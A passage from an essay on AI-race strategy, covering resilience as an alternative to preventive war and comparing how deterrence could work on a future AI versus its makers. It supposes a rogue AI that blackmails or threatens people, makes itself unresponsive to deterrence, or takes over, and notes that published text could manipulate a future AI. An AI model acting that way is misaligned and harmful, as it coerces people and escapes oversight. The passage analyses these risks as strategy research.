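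Some researchers would rather reduce what a winner could gain. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be better able to withstand a rival's AI-enabled military power, whatever course the technology takes. They do not intend this to slow the race, but it could weaken the motive for racing. If resilience cut the value of success in the earlier example from 100 to 20, sabotage would need to work only 75% of the time to deter the project without further punishment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) continues the dispute over racing, arguing that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

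### The AI and its makers compared

Deterrence needs somebody who exists, receives the message, believes it and can still change course.

| Requirement | Future AI | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Exists when people announce the punishment | no | yes |
| Receives the message | probably, if it reads what people have written about AI before it acts | yes, though the red line may be unclear |
| Believes it | only if it thinks a simulation is likely enough and expects people to keep their promise | only if they think rivals can find the project and would risk a war to stop it |
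| Can still change course | until it acts, unless it has made itself unable to respond | until the project succeeds |

The makers are easier to deter than the agent on most of these counts. Their opponents can also use denial, since sabotage can stop a project even if its makers never believed the threat. But if a rogue AI doesn't believe Nelson's promise, or doesn't care about it, nobody survives to try something else.

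Deterring the makers does not necessarily deter blackmail by the AI they build, however. Rivals who fear domination would attack a project whether its AI was likely to threaten people, like the one Roko imagined, or to treat them well, so the makers would be no safer from attack if they chose the kinder design. To influence that choice, rivals would have to tolerate projects that could show their AI would not make threats, but the inspections proposed so far mostly check where the chips are and what they are being used for.

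Makers also decide whether an AI can respond to promises like Nelson's. The critic who worked out the rule for self-modification concluded that any AI people build should believe it could be in a simulation. But if a published promise can sway an AI, other people's messages may sway it too. Turchin warns that hackers could use plain text to influence a future AI, and a blackmailer could threaten to simulate it and punish it for being kind.
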